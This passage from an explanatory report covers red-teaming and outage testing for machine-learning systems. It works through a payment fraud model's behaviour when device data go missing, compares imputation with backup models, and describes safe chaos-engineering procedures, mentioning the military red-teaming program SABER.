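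Assessors also need to redo the ranking when the system changes. After their first analysis, Robbins and colleagues redesigned the hospital robot so that it could mistake a patient only if several unlikely and independent failures occurred together. They also added a second positioning system, similar to indoor GPS, to detect when the robot was lost. The new components introduced new failure modes, and a second pass through the process identified 58 risks. The team tested these offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, and judged them adequately controlled. The pilot shows how scoping can proceed in rounds, but it is weaker evidence that the robot was safe, because the team reports no failure rates and did not put into practice its plan for keeping the robot safe in service.

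Part of the testing time should stay unassigned. A conventional test plan spreads its tests over the range of expected conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. The Department of Defense warns that this assumption often fails for machine-learning models, so a conventional plan can describe average performance well and still miss the worst cases. To find those cases, it recommends sequential red-teaming, in which each result determines the next test. If the payment model works correctly during a six-hour outage but behaves oddly for ten minutes when the data return, the team should be free to spend the afternoon investigating those ten minutes.

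### Rules, stop conditions and pass criteria

Before testing, the team and the company should agree on rules of engagement that set which environments and hours are allowed, whether the test may affect real customers, and who must know in advance. If the reviewers know about the test, the team cannot measure how long they would take to notice an outage. But if nobody on duty knows, a real outage during the exercise could look like part of it. Telling one senior person on each shift is usually enough.

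Stop conditions are measurable limits at which the team ends the simulated outage. The payment company might choose 50 wrongly declined customers, a 30-minute wait for review, or any real incident elsewhere in the business. One named person should have the authority to stop the test without asking anyone.

Pass criteria state what result would be good enough, for example that somebody on duty notices the missing device data within 15 minutes. The company should set this limit in advance, because people who have just seen a result of 40 minutes will find reasons to accept it. The criteria also have to cover more than one kind of error. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. Training would then increase false alarms, possibly until the detector was unusable on a mission. Likewise, if the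 payment company measured only fraud, a model that declined every payment during an outage would pass with a perfect score.

Some testers instead find out where a system fails and use the results to set its operating limits. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes the method. The firm feeds a model increasingly difficult inputs until it fails, then sets limits that keep the system short of those points. The inputs include predictable conditions, such as fog or a rotated image, and small changes that nobody would expect to matter.

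In this case study, Advai is describing its own product. It calls such testing the "gold standard" but names no client and gives no measurements, so the case study cannot show how well the limits worked. Its list of limitations is more informative. The testing is not exhaustive, the limits need continual re-evaluation, and the customer needs internal expertise to match the failures to the level of risk it will accept. At the payment company, a tester might find that losses rise steeply after four hours without device data. The company should then decide whether three hours is acceptable, because it bears the losses.

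### When the scope is an attacker

SABER, the red-teaming program for military AI at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, deliberately has a different scope, covering enemy attacks rather than natural failures. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much work has already gone into natural degradation, such as a change in the environment, while the risks from an enemy on the battlefield remain largely unknown. Under the program design presented to potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the red team may use physical tricks, electronic warfare, hacking or adversarial inputs, but they must affect the AI. An attack that only disables ordinary computers or radios is out of scope. A mud-covered camera would also be out of scope, though the vehicle relying on it might behave just as if an enemy had blinded the camera.

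DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan for two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. The red team tries to slow the vehicle and make the drone fail its missions. Each exercise contains four experiments of at least seven days each.

SABER's planners did fix their success criterion in advance. The red team's effectiveness is

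*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalized scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. By the third experiment, *R* should be 20% above its starting value.

If the weights are equal and an attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 40% of normal, with *T* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.3, then *R* is 2.5. If the team learns to prepare the same attack faster, so that *T* falls to 0.2, *R* rises to 3.3. This one-third improvement is well past the target, although the vehicle is no slower than before. The problem is worse for the drone. Bastian defines *P* for the drone as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate, which rises when attacks work better, so a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score. This may just be a mistake on a slide,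 but it is a good reason to test any pass criterion on invented results before adopting it.

The program was still at an early stage in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract award to the defense company BAE Systems dated February 1. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the $3.9 million contract covers developing techniques and tools for assessing battlefield AI. The plan allows 24 months, so the program will run until early 2028 if that period began with the award.

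Military testing can cover accidents as well as attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a committee advising the US Air Force, defines "AI corruption" to include unintentional causes, such as fog that distorts a sensor's input or a hardware fault. Most of the chapter is about attackers, but it also proposes that testers make a model fail on purpose and check that the monitor detects the failure. This test works whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The committee also wants red teams and ordinary testers to work closely together, so that testers can check for the threats red teams find.

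### Who should be on the team?

People who built a system tend to share assumptions they no longer notice. At the payment company, everyone may believe that the supplier has a backup server in another city because somebody said so years ago. An outsider is more likely to ask for proof. But they won't know that one program fills missing device data with zeros while another uses an average, and they could spend days testing a feed that nothing depends on anymore.

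The drone wargame gives a rough idea of what outsiders contribute. The attackers had incomplete knowledge of the system, yet Walsh and colleagues found that the defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks (52%). The defenders had also overlooked the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. But the attackers' incomplete knowledge also led them to plan to disguise themselves as friendly troops, which failed because the defenders used visual tags to identify their own side. Two groups of insiders working separately would also have produced different lists, so the 52% can't be attributed entirely to the attackers' independence.

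Mixed teams try to get both kinds of knowledge. Smith and colleagues recommend that the assessment team include experts in machine learning and in attacks on it, all of whom understand the system and its field of use. The team should receive all available information and, ideally, interview the developers about whatever the documents leave out. The Department of Defense also expects independent government testers to consult closely with the data scientists who prepared the data, and wants the contract to guarantee this access.

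A team of insiders and outsiders can still go wrong if the insiders speak first and everyone else adopts their view of what could fail. To guard against this, the two groups can write separate lists of scenarios before comparing them, which is in effect what happened in the wargame. The insiders can then explain which scenarios are impossible and help simulate the rest, while the outsiders keep the final say on what to test and how to report it.

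How independent a team needs to be depends on the decision its assessment will inform. MITRE's staff assessed the hospital robot they had developed. This was a sensible way to improve an early design, but their assessment would be weak evidence for a hospital deciding whether to buy one. For government purchases, Robbins and colleagues assign the testing to an organization that works independently of the developers.

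The same concern applies to the people who operate the system during a test. The Department of Defense relays its AI office's advice to assess training with representative soldiers rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. For the payment company, that means testing with the reviewers who normally work on Friday nights.

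## What does a model do when a key input disappears?

When a payment company loses its device data, its fraud model may let all fraud through or turn away thousands of honest customers. The outcome can depend on a default value a programmer set years earlier.

### What the software fills in

The simplest substitute for a missing value is zero. The software can also use the feature's average in the training data, or repeat the last value it received. If the model accepts a marker for missing values, such as NaN ("not a number"), the software can pass that instead. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) describes a common combination, in which the software fills in a value and adds a *missingness indicator*, an extra feature that is 1 if the original value was missing and 0 otherwise.

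A single setting can change what these substitutes mean. According to *Advanced Topics* in the documentation for LightGBM, a widely used library for building decision-tree models, the default marker for a missing value is NaN, and entries left out of some compact data formats are read as zeros. An optional setting makes LightGBM treat every zero as missing, including genuine ones. A customer who has used a phone zero times before would then look the same as one whose device data never arrived.

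### The payment model in numbers

To see what each substitute does, it helps to shrink the payment company's model to two yes-or-no features and leave out the human reviewers. *D* is 1 if the device is unfamiliar and 0 if the customer has used it before. *A* is 1 if the amount is unusual for that card. The model computes

score = 3*D* + 2*A*

and blocks any payment that scores 5 or more, so it blocks a payment only if both signs are present. On a typical day the company handles 100,000 payments, of which 200 are frauds.

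| Signs present | Score | Frauds | Legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 140 | 300 |
| Unfamiliar device only | 3 | 30 | 9,700 |
| Unusual amount only | 2 | 20 | 4,800 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 85,000 |

Now the device feed fails for a whole day, and the software fills in the same value of *D* for every payment.

| Value of *D* | Frauds blocked | Legitimate payments blocked | Accuracy |
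|---|---|---|---|
| True value (normal day) | 140 | 300 | 99.64% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.80% |
| 0.10 (the average) | 0 | 0 | 99.80% |
| 1 | 160 | 5,100 | 94.86% |

When the missing input is replaced with zero or the average, the model stops blocking anything, and its accuracy goes up. On a normal day it makes 360 mistakes, because it misses 60 frauds and blocks 300 honest customers. During the outage it makes only 200, because it misses all 200 frauds but blocks no honest customers. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and frauds are so rare that a model that approves everything is still highly accurate. A red team has to report missed frauds and blocked customers separately, because accuracy alone would lead it to conclude that the company is better off without its device data.

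Replacing the missing input with its average is harder to detect than replacing it with zero. Every device is then treated as one-tenth unfamiliar, a value no real device has, and the highest possible score falls to about 2.3. But the day's average score stays at 0.41, the same as before the outage, so a monitor that tracks it would raise no alarm while the number of blocked payments fell from 440 to none.

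Filling in 1 makes the model block every payment of an unusual amount, whatever device it comes from. The company catches 20 more frauds than usual but blocks 17 times as many honest customers. Whether that is better than blocking nobody depends on what a fraud and a lost sale cost, so the people who run the business should choose the default.

A default of zero can be strict or lenient. At Cloudflare, bot scores of zero got real people blocked, and a zero would be strict here too if the feature counted how often the customer had used the device. A tester needs to know how the feature is coded to predict what a default will do.

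If the system repeats the last known value, the result depends on the last payment before the outage. If that payment came from a familiar device, which is about 90% likely, the company blocks nothing until the feed returns. If it came from an unfamiliar device, the company blocks every payment of an unusual amount. A red team that simulated this outage once would probably see only the first outcome.

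### How different models respond

The payment model is a *linear model*, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a feature with weight *w* and true value *x* is missing and the software fills in *c*, the score changes by *w*(*c* − *x*). If the software fills in zero for an unfamiliar device, the score drops by 3 points, whatever the other features are.

A *decision tree* sends each payment through a series of tests, such as "is the device unfamiliar?", until it reaches a verdict. Some tree libraries can learn a *default branch* for payments with a missing value. During training, the library tries sending these payments down each branch of a test and keeps the direction that gives the smaller error. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that library's tree models do this, but its linear models treat missing values as zero. Switching between these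 model types could therefore change what happens in an outage, even with the same library and data.

A tree can't learn a default branch for missing values if the device feed never failed while the company was collecting its training data. In that case, the machine-learning platform H2O sends missing values down the branch that most of the training data took, according to *Missing Values*, a page in its documentation. About 90% of payments come from familiar devices, so during an outage every payment would go down the "familiar" branch, and a tree that made the same decisions as the payment model would block nothing. Some other software silently turns the missing-value marker into a zero in this situation, so a team has to test the library and version that the company runs.

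Trees have one advantage over linear models, which is that a missing feature does no harm to a payment that never reaches a test of that feature. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, measured how often models use a value that is missing. On a credit-risk dataset of about 10,500 records, a single tree did so for 5.7% of the records and a linear model for 75.4%. The figure for a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many trees, was 65.4%, because one tree that tests the missing feature is enough to count. (These percentages show how often a model uses a filled-in value, but not how often that changes the decision.)

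They also trained models with a penalty for using features that are often missing. For the random forest, this cut the share from 65.4% to 5.8%. Its ability to rank bad risks above good ones fell only from 77.3 to 76.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. That is a small loss for protection against everyday gaps. But the penalty depends on how often a feature was missing in training, so a feed that never failed during training would carry no penalty, and the model could depend on it completely. Stempfle and colleagues warn that their models may also do worse if the pattern of missing values changes after training.

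Neural networks pass inputs through several layers of nonlinear calculation, so no simple formula gives the effect of substituting a value for a missing input. When a whole stream of input is gone, such as every image, the software can substitute zeros, a special mask, or a "null" value that the network learned in training, according to *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026). For tables of numbers, H2O's Driverless AI gives neural networks −5 in place of a missing value by default, which marks it as an extreme outlier, according to *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*. Users can choose 0 instead to substitute the average. If the training data contained few or no such outliers, nobody can predict how the network will respond to one.

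A missingness indicator can fail in the same way. If it was 0 in every training record, training never adjusted the weights attached to it, and they may still have their random starting values. The first outage then sets the indicator to 1 for every payment, which adds an arbitrary amount to the calculation. More complex designs do not reliably solve the problem. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) tested three specialized methods on medical data and found that they did not consistently beat a simple network when inputs were missing.

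### When a gap is itself a clue

Values often go missing for a reason, so the fact that a value is missing can help a model make predictions. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a model that estimates whether an accident victim has a severe brain injury. One feature is whether the patient takes blood thinners. An unconscious patient can't answer the question, so a blank is evidence of a brain injury.

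A model could estimate the chance of injury from only the values that staff recorded, or it could also take into account which values are missing. If the pattern of missing values is informative, the second estimate is more accurate, provided that values go missing for the same reasons in use as in training. Catoire and colleagues call a change in those reasons *missingness shift*, and it can distort the estimate enough to cancel the benefit.

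An outage is an extreme missingness shift, a change in which data are missing and why. If the hospital's computer failed to save the answers about medication, patients who were awake would have blanks too, and a model that had learned to associate blanks with unconscious patients would overestimate their risk.

The same thing could happen at the payment company. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that 1,000 of the 100,000 daily payments normally arrive without device data because the customer's browser blocks the supplier's program, and that 20 of these are frauds. Their fraud rate is 2%, ten times the overall rate of 0.2%, so the model learns to treat missing device data as suspicious. When the supplier goes down, all 100,000 payments arrive without device data, but their fraud rate is still 0.2%, so the model overestimates the risk of a typical payment about tenfold. If payments without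 device data had usually come from loyal customers with an old version of the app, the model would underestimate the risk instead.

The software can often tell the two causes apart, because a supplier that is down answers no requests, while a customer who blocks the program produces a single gap. It could pass the model a different marker for each. The model would still need training examples with the outage marker, which engineers can create by deleting device data from randomly chosen records. Because the deletions are random, the marker is unrelated to fraud, and the model learns to rely on the other features when the marker appears.

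Zeru AI scores the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets from 0 to 1,000. Its old formula recorded missing data as zero, so a wallet with missing records looked inactive. In *zScore-N*, Girish, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) at the company trained a neural network to produce these scores, using data with values randomly deleted. When they replaced 10% of the feature values with zeros, the old formula's scores were typically off by 51.4 points and were 12.5 points too low on average. An ordinary network was typically off by 56.3 points. A network trained with random deletion, with extra inputs marking which values were missing, was off by 17.9.

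With complete data, the protected network's score differed from the formula's by 7.96 points, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary network. The company accepted the larger difference because 65% of its wallets already had a gap in one of the input fields. A company whose feed fails for one day a year might decide differently. The test measured only how closely the network matched the company's own formula, which may be wrong about the wallets. It also never removed more than 40% of the values, and in a full outage the other features may hold too little information for any training method to help.

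### Training for the worst deletion

Engineers can also train a model to withstand the loss of the inputs it relies on most. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat this as a two-player game. One player chooses the model's weights. The other sees the weights and then deletes the *K* features whose loss would do the most damage, by setting them to zero.

Their method applies to linear models. Let *y* be +1 for a fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment, and let *b* be the blocking threshold. The *margin* of a payment is

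*m* = *y*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … − *b*)

A positive margin means the model makes the right decision, and a larger one means it does so with more room to spare. Each feature contributes one term, *yw*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, to the margin. The most harmful deletion removes the largest of these terms, so the margin that remains is

*m*ₖ = *m* − (the sum of the *K* largest terms *yw*ⱼ*x*ⱼ)

In the payment model, the only possible scores are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so a threshold of 4 gives the same decisions as blocking at 5. A fraud with both signs has a margin of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, where 3 comes from the device, 2 from the amount and −4 from the threshold. If *K* is 1, the most harmful deletion removes the device, so the margin falls to −2 and the fraud gets through. A legitimate payment from an unfamiliar device with an ordinary amount also has a margin of 1. Its worst-case margin is still 1, because the device counts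 against the right decision and deleting it would only help.

In ordinary training of this kind, a payment incurs no penalty if its margin is at least 1, and the penalty grows as the margin falls below that. Globerson and Roweis replace *m* with *m*ₖ in the penalty, so a payment avoids it only if the margin would still be at least 1 after losing its *K* most helpful terms. Training still keeps the weights small. The result is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve.

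A model tends to handle the loss of an input better when its weight is spread over more features. For example, a fraud might show three warning signs to a model with a blocking threshold of 3. If the signs have weights of 4, 1 and 1, the fraud scores 6, but if the first sign disappears, it scores only 2 and gets through. If each weight is 2, the fraud also scores 6, but it still scores 4 after losing any one sign, so the model blocks it.

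The even weights have a drawback when the feed works. A payment with only the first sign scores 4 under the uneven weights, and the model blocks it, but under the even weights it scores 2 and goes through. If the first sign is the best evidence of fraud, the even weights give it too little influence.

Globerson and Roweis trained models to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from 50 examples of each, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels. Their method lost less accuracy than a standard linear model. On spam filtering it did better even when they deleted nothing, perhaps because the standard model had overfitted its 50 training emails. A payment company with millions of records should not expect the same gain. The choice of *K* also matters. For one pair of digits with 50 pixels deleted, performance improved until *K* reached 25, then stopped improving. The method also requires more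 computation. With 1,000 records and 1,000 features, it has on the order of a million variables to solve for, compared with about 2,000 for the standard model.

The opponent in this game can delete different features from each payment, which is more pessimistic than an outage, where every payment loses the same ones. Globerson and Roweis also describe a version in which the opponent must choose one set of features for all records. This version is harder to solve because the computer may have to try every possible set, and there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 features out of 30. Most of those sets are irrelevant to feed outages. If the features come from three feeds, a team preparing to lose any one of them has three sets to try.

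Training a model for the worst case may also be too cautious. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) trained models for the average effect of random deletions, and they made fewer errors on damaged digit images than models trained with the worst-case method. But scattered missing pixels are a much milder problem than a lost feed, because neighboring pixels usually contain much the same information.

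### Why feature-importance scores mislead

Many tools provide *feature-importance scores*, which estimate how much a model's performance depends on each feature. These scores are useful for understanding a model under normal conditions but can be badly wrong about the effects of an outage. A team with little time that tests only the loss of the highest-scoring features may therefore miss serious failures.

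In the payment example, a tool that measured importance as the drop in accuracy when *D* is set to zero would give the device feature a negative score, because accuracy rises by 0.16 percentage points. The ranking depends on the performance measure and the substitute value, and both may differ from the company's own measure and default.

Correlated features cause a more general problem. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, describe two features that are always equal, either of which predicts the outcome perfectly. A tree needs only one of them, so training leaves the other out, and its importance is zero. If the feature in the tree goes missing, the tree can't use the other one, even though it is still arriving. The importance scores describe this tree correctly, but they don't show that the company could easily have protected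 itself by using the other feature.

The opposite error occurs when correlated features fail together. Suppose the device supplier sends a second feature, *D*₂, that always agrees with *D*, and the model uses whichever is larger:

score = 3 × (the larger of *D* and *D*₂) + 2*A*

Features *D* and *D*₂ come from the same supplier, and when its server goes down, the model loses both and blocks no frauds. Testing one feature at a time doesn't reveal this. If a tester sets only one of them to zero, the model uses the other and still blocks 140 frauds, so each feature looks worthless.

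The *Shapley value*, a more sophisticated score from game theory, reduces this error but does not remove it. It averages the effect of removing a feature over all combinations of the other features. With zero as the substitute, the 140 blocked frauds divide into about 93 for *A* and 23 for each device feature. Adding the two device features together suggests that an outage would let about 47 more frauds through, but the true number is 140. The average includes many combinations that will never occur, such as losing *A* and *D*₂ but keeping *D*, while an outage is one particular combination.

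Globerson and Roweis note that, in their method, the features whose removal does the most damage are usually, but not necessarily, informative by themselves. The safest approach for a red team is to remove all of a feed's features at once, substitute what the real software would use, and count the resulting decisions.

### Backup models trained without the feature

The company could also train a second model that never uses device data and switch to it during an outage. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared this approach with imputation on 15 datasets. They trained decision trees on complete data, then deleted the most influential features from the test records. Filling in missing values predicted from the other features reduced accuracy by an average of 8.73% relative to having all the data. A method that averages over the possible values reduced it by 12.98%. Models trained without the missing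 features lost only 3.76%. With a type of linear model, this approach also beat imputation on all 15 datasets, though by less.

The backup models did better partly because training them without the missing input adjusted the weights of the remaining features. Suppose a foreign delivery address is a good sign of fraud but usually comes with an unfamiliar device. A model trained with device data can rely on the device and give the address little weight. If the device data disappear and the software fills in an average, that weight stays the same and is now too low. A model trained without device data can give the address more weight from the start.

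How much imputation helps depends on how well the other features can predict the missing one. When they predicted it almost perfectly, imputation worked as well as a backup model. As the prediction got worse, imputation lost accuracy much sooner than the backup model did.

Recent work, mostly in medicine, has studied a version of this idea called *pattern sub-models*, which uses one model for each combination of available features. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) points out that *P* features require 2^*P* models, so 30 features would need more than a billion. Each model also learns only from records with its own combination, so it can have very little data. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), a case study based on health records, some of the 16 combinations had only one patient.

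Catoire and colleagues compared pattern sub-models with imputation on 678 accident victims, 147 of whom had severe injuries. The sub-models had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) of 0.165, compared with 0.228 for imputation. But among the 15 patients who lacked the same two features, the sub-models did worse, at 0.343 compared with 0.236, probably because they had so few patients to learn from. The overall result is weaker evidence against imputation than it looks, because predicting the same 21.7% risk for every patient would have scored 0.170, which is better than the imputation model and only slightly worse than the sub-models.

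Pattern sub-models are easier to build for feed outages. An outage removes whole groups of features, so the number of backup models depends on the number of feeds. If device data and card history are the only feeds the payment company could lose while still receiving payments, it needs three backups: one for each feed and one for losing both. It also has plenty of training data, because it can train each backup on all its complete records after deleting the columns that the outage would remove. This is better than training only on payments that happened to lack device data, since those may be unusually risky and the backup could then overestimate the risk of ordinary payments during an outage.

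*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) tests a way to improve imputation itself. The method starts with an ordinary substitute for the missing value and learns a correction that makes the final prediction more accurate, even if the filled-in value is further from the truth. On 36 datasets in which the share of missing values differed between training and use, ordinary imputation kept about 70% of the accuracy the model had with complete data, and the new method kept 82%.

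The gains came when at least half of the values were missing in use. When the share of missing values rose from 30% in training to 50% in use, their method beat the best ordinary method in 82% of cases, by an average of 14 percentage points. When the share rose from 10% to 30%, their method was slightly worse on average. They found only a weak relationship between how accurately a method fills in values and how accurate the final predictions are. A supplier's claim that its software reconstructs missing data to within 5% is therefore weak evidence of how many frauds the company would miss.

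Salvador and colleagues did not compare their method with a backup model. They left out datasets in which one outcome was more than ten times as common as another, which would exclude payment data where one payment in 500 is fraudulent. They also deleted each feature from only some of the records. *Missing Features Reconstruction and Its Impact on Classification Accuracy* (2019) notes that most imputation methods were not designed for the loss of an entire feature, as happens in an outage. The evidence that backup models do better is therefore stronger for outages, although much of it comes from a paper almost 20 years old.

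In the two-feature payment example, even a backup model would help little, because the amount barely predicts whether the device is unfamiliar. Of the payments with an unusual amount, 8% come from an unfamiliar device, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on the amount alone can block all 5,260 payments with an unusual amount or none of them, the same two results that the substitutes gave. The company could also send those payments to its human reviewers, but 5,260 is about 12 times the 440 payments it blocks on a normal day.

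## How is a feed outage simulated safely?

To simulate a feed outage, a team stops the data somewhere between the supplier and the model and watches what the whole system does. As a shortcut, the earlier calculations for the payment model used the same substitute value in the device column for every payment, but a real outage may never produce such a column.

### Where to cut the feed

At the payment company, device data start at the supplier's server (the source) and cross the internet (the transport). The company's software checks the data and puts them in a *feature store*, a database that keeps features ready for use. The model then reads them as input. A tester can inject a fault at any of these points.

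Suppose the software tries to reach the supplier up to three times, waits up to 300 milliseconds each time, and has to decide on each payment within 800 milliseconds. If the server is off and refuses connections, all three tries fail almost at once, the software fills in its default, and the model scores the payment. If the server accepts connections but never answers, the three tries take 900 milliseconds, so time runs out before the model can score the payment, and the outcome depends on what the shop does when it gets no reply. A tester who only blanks the device column would see just the first result.

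The tester would also bypass the *cache*, a store of recent answers that the software can reuse. If all three tries fail, the software might fall back on the supplier's last answer for the same card. It would then attribute the owner's familiar phone to a thief using a stolen card number, making the thief look safer than on a normal day. Validation can also change the outcome. A check might switch the company to its simple rule, without running the model, whenever too many values are blank. Values that the tester blanks after that check won't trigger the switch.

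Many alarms also monitor systems upstream of the model. The teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed watch for feature tables that are empty or have stopped updating, and for failed calls to the feature store. Blanking the model's input triggers none of these alarms, so this test can't show how long a real outage would go unnoticed.

Blanking a column is still a quick way to compare substitute values. For most other purposes, the team should cut the feed as far upstream as it can. The payment company can't switch off its supplier's server, but it can substitute a small program that refuses, delays or repeats answers. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a tool that applies the same principle to systems that look up documents before a language model answers a question. The tester picks a stage, a type of fault and the number of questions to affect, and the later stages then process the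 damaged output.

### Five settings for a test

The settings in this table run from the least realistic and risky to the most.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, replayed without the feed | Wrong decisions, checked against known outcomes | Reactions of customers and staff |
| A test copy of the system | Timeouts, retries, caches and the switch to the fallback | Real traffic, and ways the live system differs from the copy |
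| A shadow run on live data, with its outputs unused | Decisions on current payments | What customers and reviewers would do next |
| A small share of live traffic | Real effects on customers | Overload, and problems in small groups |
| A live drill | Overload, communication and the response of staff | Most scenarios, because a company can hold few drills |

Replaying last year's payments lets the team count missed frauds the same afternoon because the outcomes are already known, whereas any live test means waiting months for disputes. However, replay doesn't include customers' reactions to what the system does. For example, a customer whose payment fails may try again with another card.

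Testers can repeat a fault far more often on a test copy than on a live system. For *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-part system that included document search and a language model, then ran 23 fault scenarios 100 times each, with and without various defenses. But a copy's configuration can differ significantly from the live system's, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 account of Google's disaster drills. The copy also may not be fully isolated from the live system. In *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution*, Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues (2026) report finding a service in a test environment at Uber communicating with a live one in a way that could have affected payments.

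In a shadow run, a second copy of the payment system would receive every real payment without the device data and record its decisions without acting on them. Comparing these with the live decisions would show which decisions the outage would change. The shadow copy needs its own cache, or its failed requests could overwrite good answers that the live system depends on.

Engineers disagree about whether to go further and experiment on real users. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, found that several authors have reservations about live experiments and one recommends shadow or other isolated environments. Others accept live tests if the team can control the fault. Uber rules out random faults in live traffic because a test could leave a rider stranded on the street. Netflix, where a failed test means someone can't start a film, routinely experiments on its customers.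 For the payment company, a small live test is defensible because most wrongly declined customers can pay another way. A hospital testing a diagnostic model should usually stop at the shadow run.

*What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) explains that testing on too large a share of live traffic causes customers needless trouble, while too small a share can't show whether a weakness exists. The payment company can estimate a suitable share from its own figures. Suppose it plans a six-hour test, payments arrive evenly through the day, and it has agreed to stop at 50 wrongly declined customers.

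| Share of payments in the test | Payments the model normally blocks in six hours | Chance of seeing no blocks by luck | Honest customers blocked if the default is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 33% | 13 |
| 3% | 3.3 | 4% | 38 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 0.4% | 64 |

With the outage simulated on 1% of payments, the team couldn't tell a model that had stopped blocking fraud from an ordinary quiet afternoon. At 5%, the worst default would break the limit. Simulating it on 3% avoids both problems. But Hochstein also notes that some problems appear only when many calls fail, and the payment company's reviewers would barely notice the extra work from 3% of payments.

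A drill can show what happens when many things fail at once. In one drill at Google, the organizers simulated an earthquake near its California headquarters by taking down a real data center. They also disconnected the headquarters because it was so close to the simulated earthquake. As a result, teams that tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their own workstations failed. Losing the data center also made login systems fail in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their computers. Since nobody could work, the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

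Google has also taken down data-center clusters and offices without notice. An announced drill can test whether a backup procedure works, and it is safer because people are ready to step in. An unannounced drill can also test whether anyone notices the outage.

### The procedure, step by step

For a small live test, the payment company might proceed as follows.

1. **Record normal behavior.** The team logs blocked payments, the length of the review queue and the number of alarms for at least a week, because Fridays differ from Tuesdays.
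2. **State the expected response.** For example, the simple rule takes over within one minute, and somebody on duty notices within 15.
3. **Choose two random groups of customers.** One will lose its device data, and the other is the control.
4. **Inject the fault.** The stand-in program stops answering requests for the first group, and the team logs the exact time.
5. **Hold.** The outage has to last until cached answers expire, or the test will measure only the cache.
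6. **Restore the feed.** The team lets the system recover without restarting anything by hand, unless the written procedure calls for it.
7. **Watch the recovery.** The test ends when every measure is back to normal, including any threshold that staff changed during the outage.
8. **Compare the groups.** A difference between them is probably due to the fault, while a change in both probably has another cause.

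*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix automated a similar procedure. In its example, engineers test whether people can still watch videos when the service that stores their place in each video fails. The system randomly assigns 1% of users to a test group and another 1% to a control group, keeping all of each user's requests in the same group. It creates a small, separate set of servers for each group and labels every request from the test group so that any calls to the service fail. During the test, the system counts successful video starts in both groups every second.

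Marcano and colleagues pair every test with an identical control test without the fault. Uber's apps and servers change constantly, and some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the injected faults. Without the control, a team could easily blame the fault for a change that would have happened anyway.

### What to vary

The same feed can fail in many ways, and a system that survives one may not survive another.

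| What to vary | Examples for the device feed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Total loss at once, or answers that slow down over an hour | An alarm for sudden changes may miss a gradual one |
| Duration | Ten minutes, six hours or three days | Caches expire and shifts change |
| Share of records | Every payment, or one brand of phone | A small group can disappear in the totals |
| Time of day | Friday evening or early Tuesday | Load and staffing differ |
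| Type of fault | No answers, or old ones | Old answers pass a check for missing data |
| Number of feeds | Device data alone, or card history too | The simple rule needs card history |

Even these few examples allow 96 combinations. Uber would need more than 20,000 tests to cover 61 important tasks in its apps, 50 cities and seven faults. It uses a language model to operate the apps, so engineers don't have to write each test by hand. A smaller team can start with the scenarios that ranked highest during scoping and change one setting at a time.

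The most informative delays to test are close to the longest time the software will wait. Netflix's system automatically tries a delay just below that limit, a delay just above it, and an outright failure. In one experiment that Basiri and colleagues describe, a delay of about 900 milliseconds filled every slot for waiting requests. The software then rejected new requests and gave everyone the fallback for a while, although the service was only slow. The engineers fixed this by shortening the time the software would wait. Switching the service off would probably not have exposed the problem, because requests that fail immediately don't occupy slots for long.

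To test stale data, the team can increase its age step by step until decisions get noticeably worse. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) proposes giving each feature a *freshness budget*, the greatest age at which a decision can still use it. It also proves that some budgets are impossible to meet, whatever the fallback. For example, card history that takes 20 minutes to compute is at least 20 minutes old when it becomes available, so it can never meet a 10-minute budget. The paper's experiments use artificial data and a fixed rule instead of a trained model, so a company would have to find its own budgets by testing.

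### What to measure

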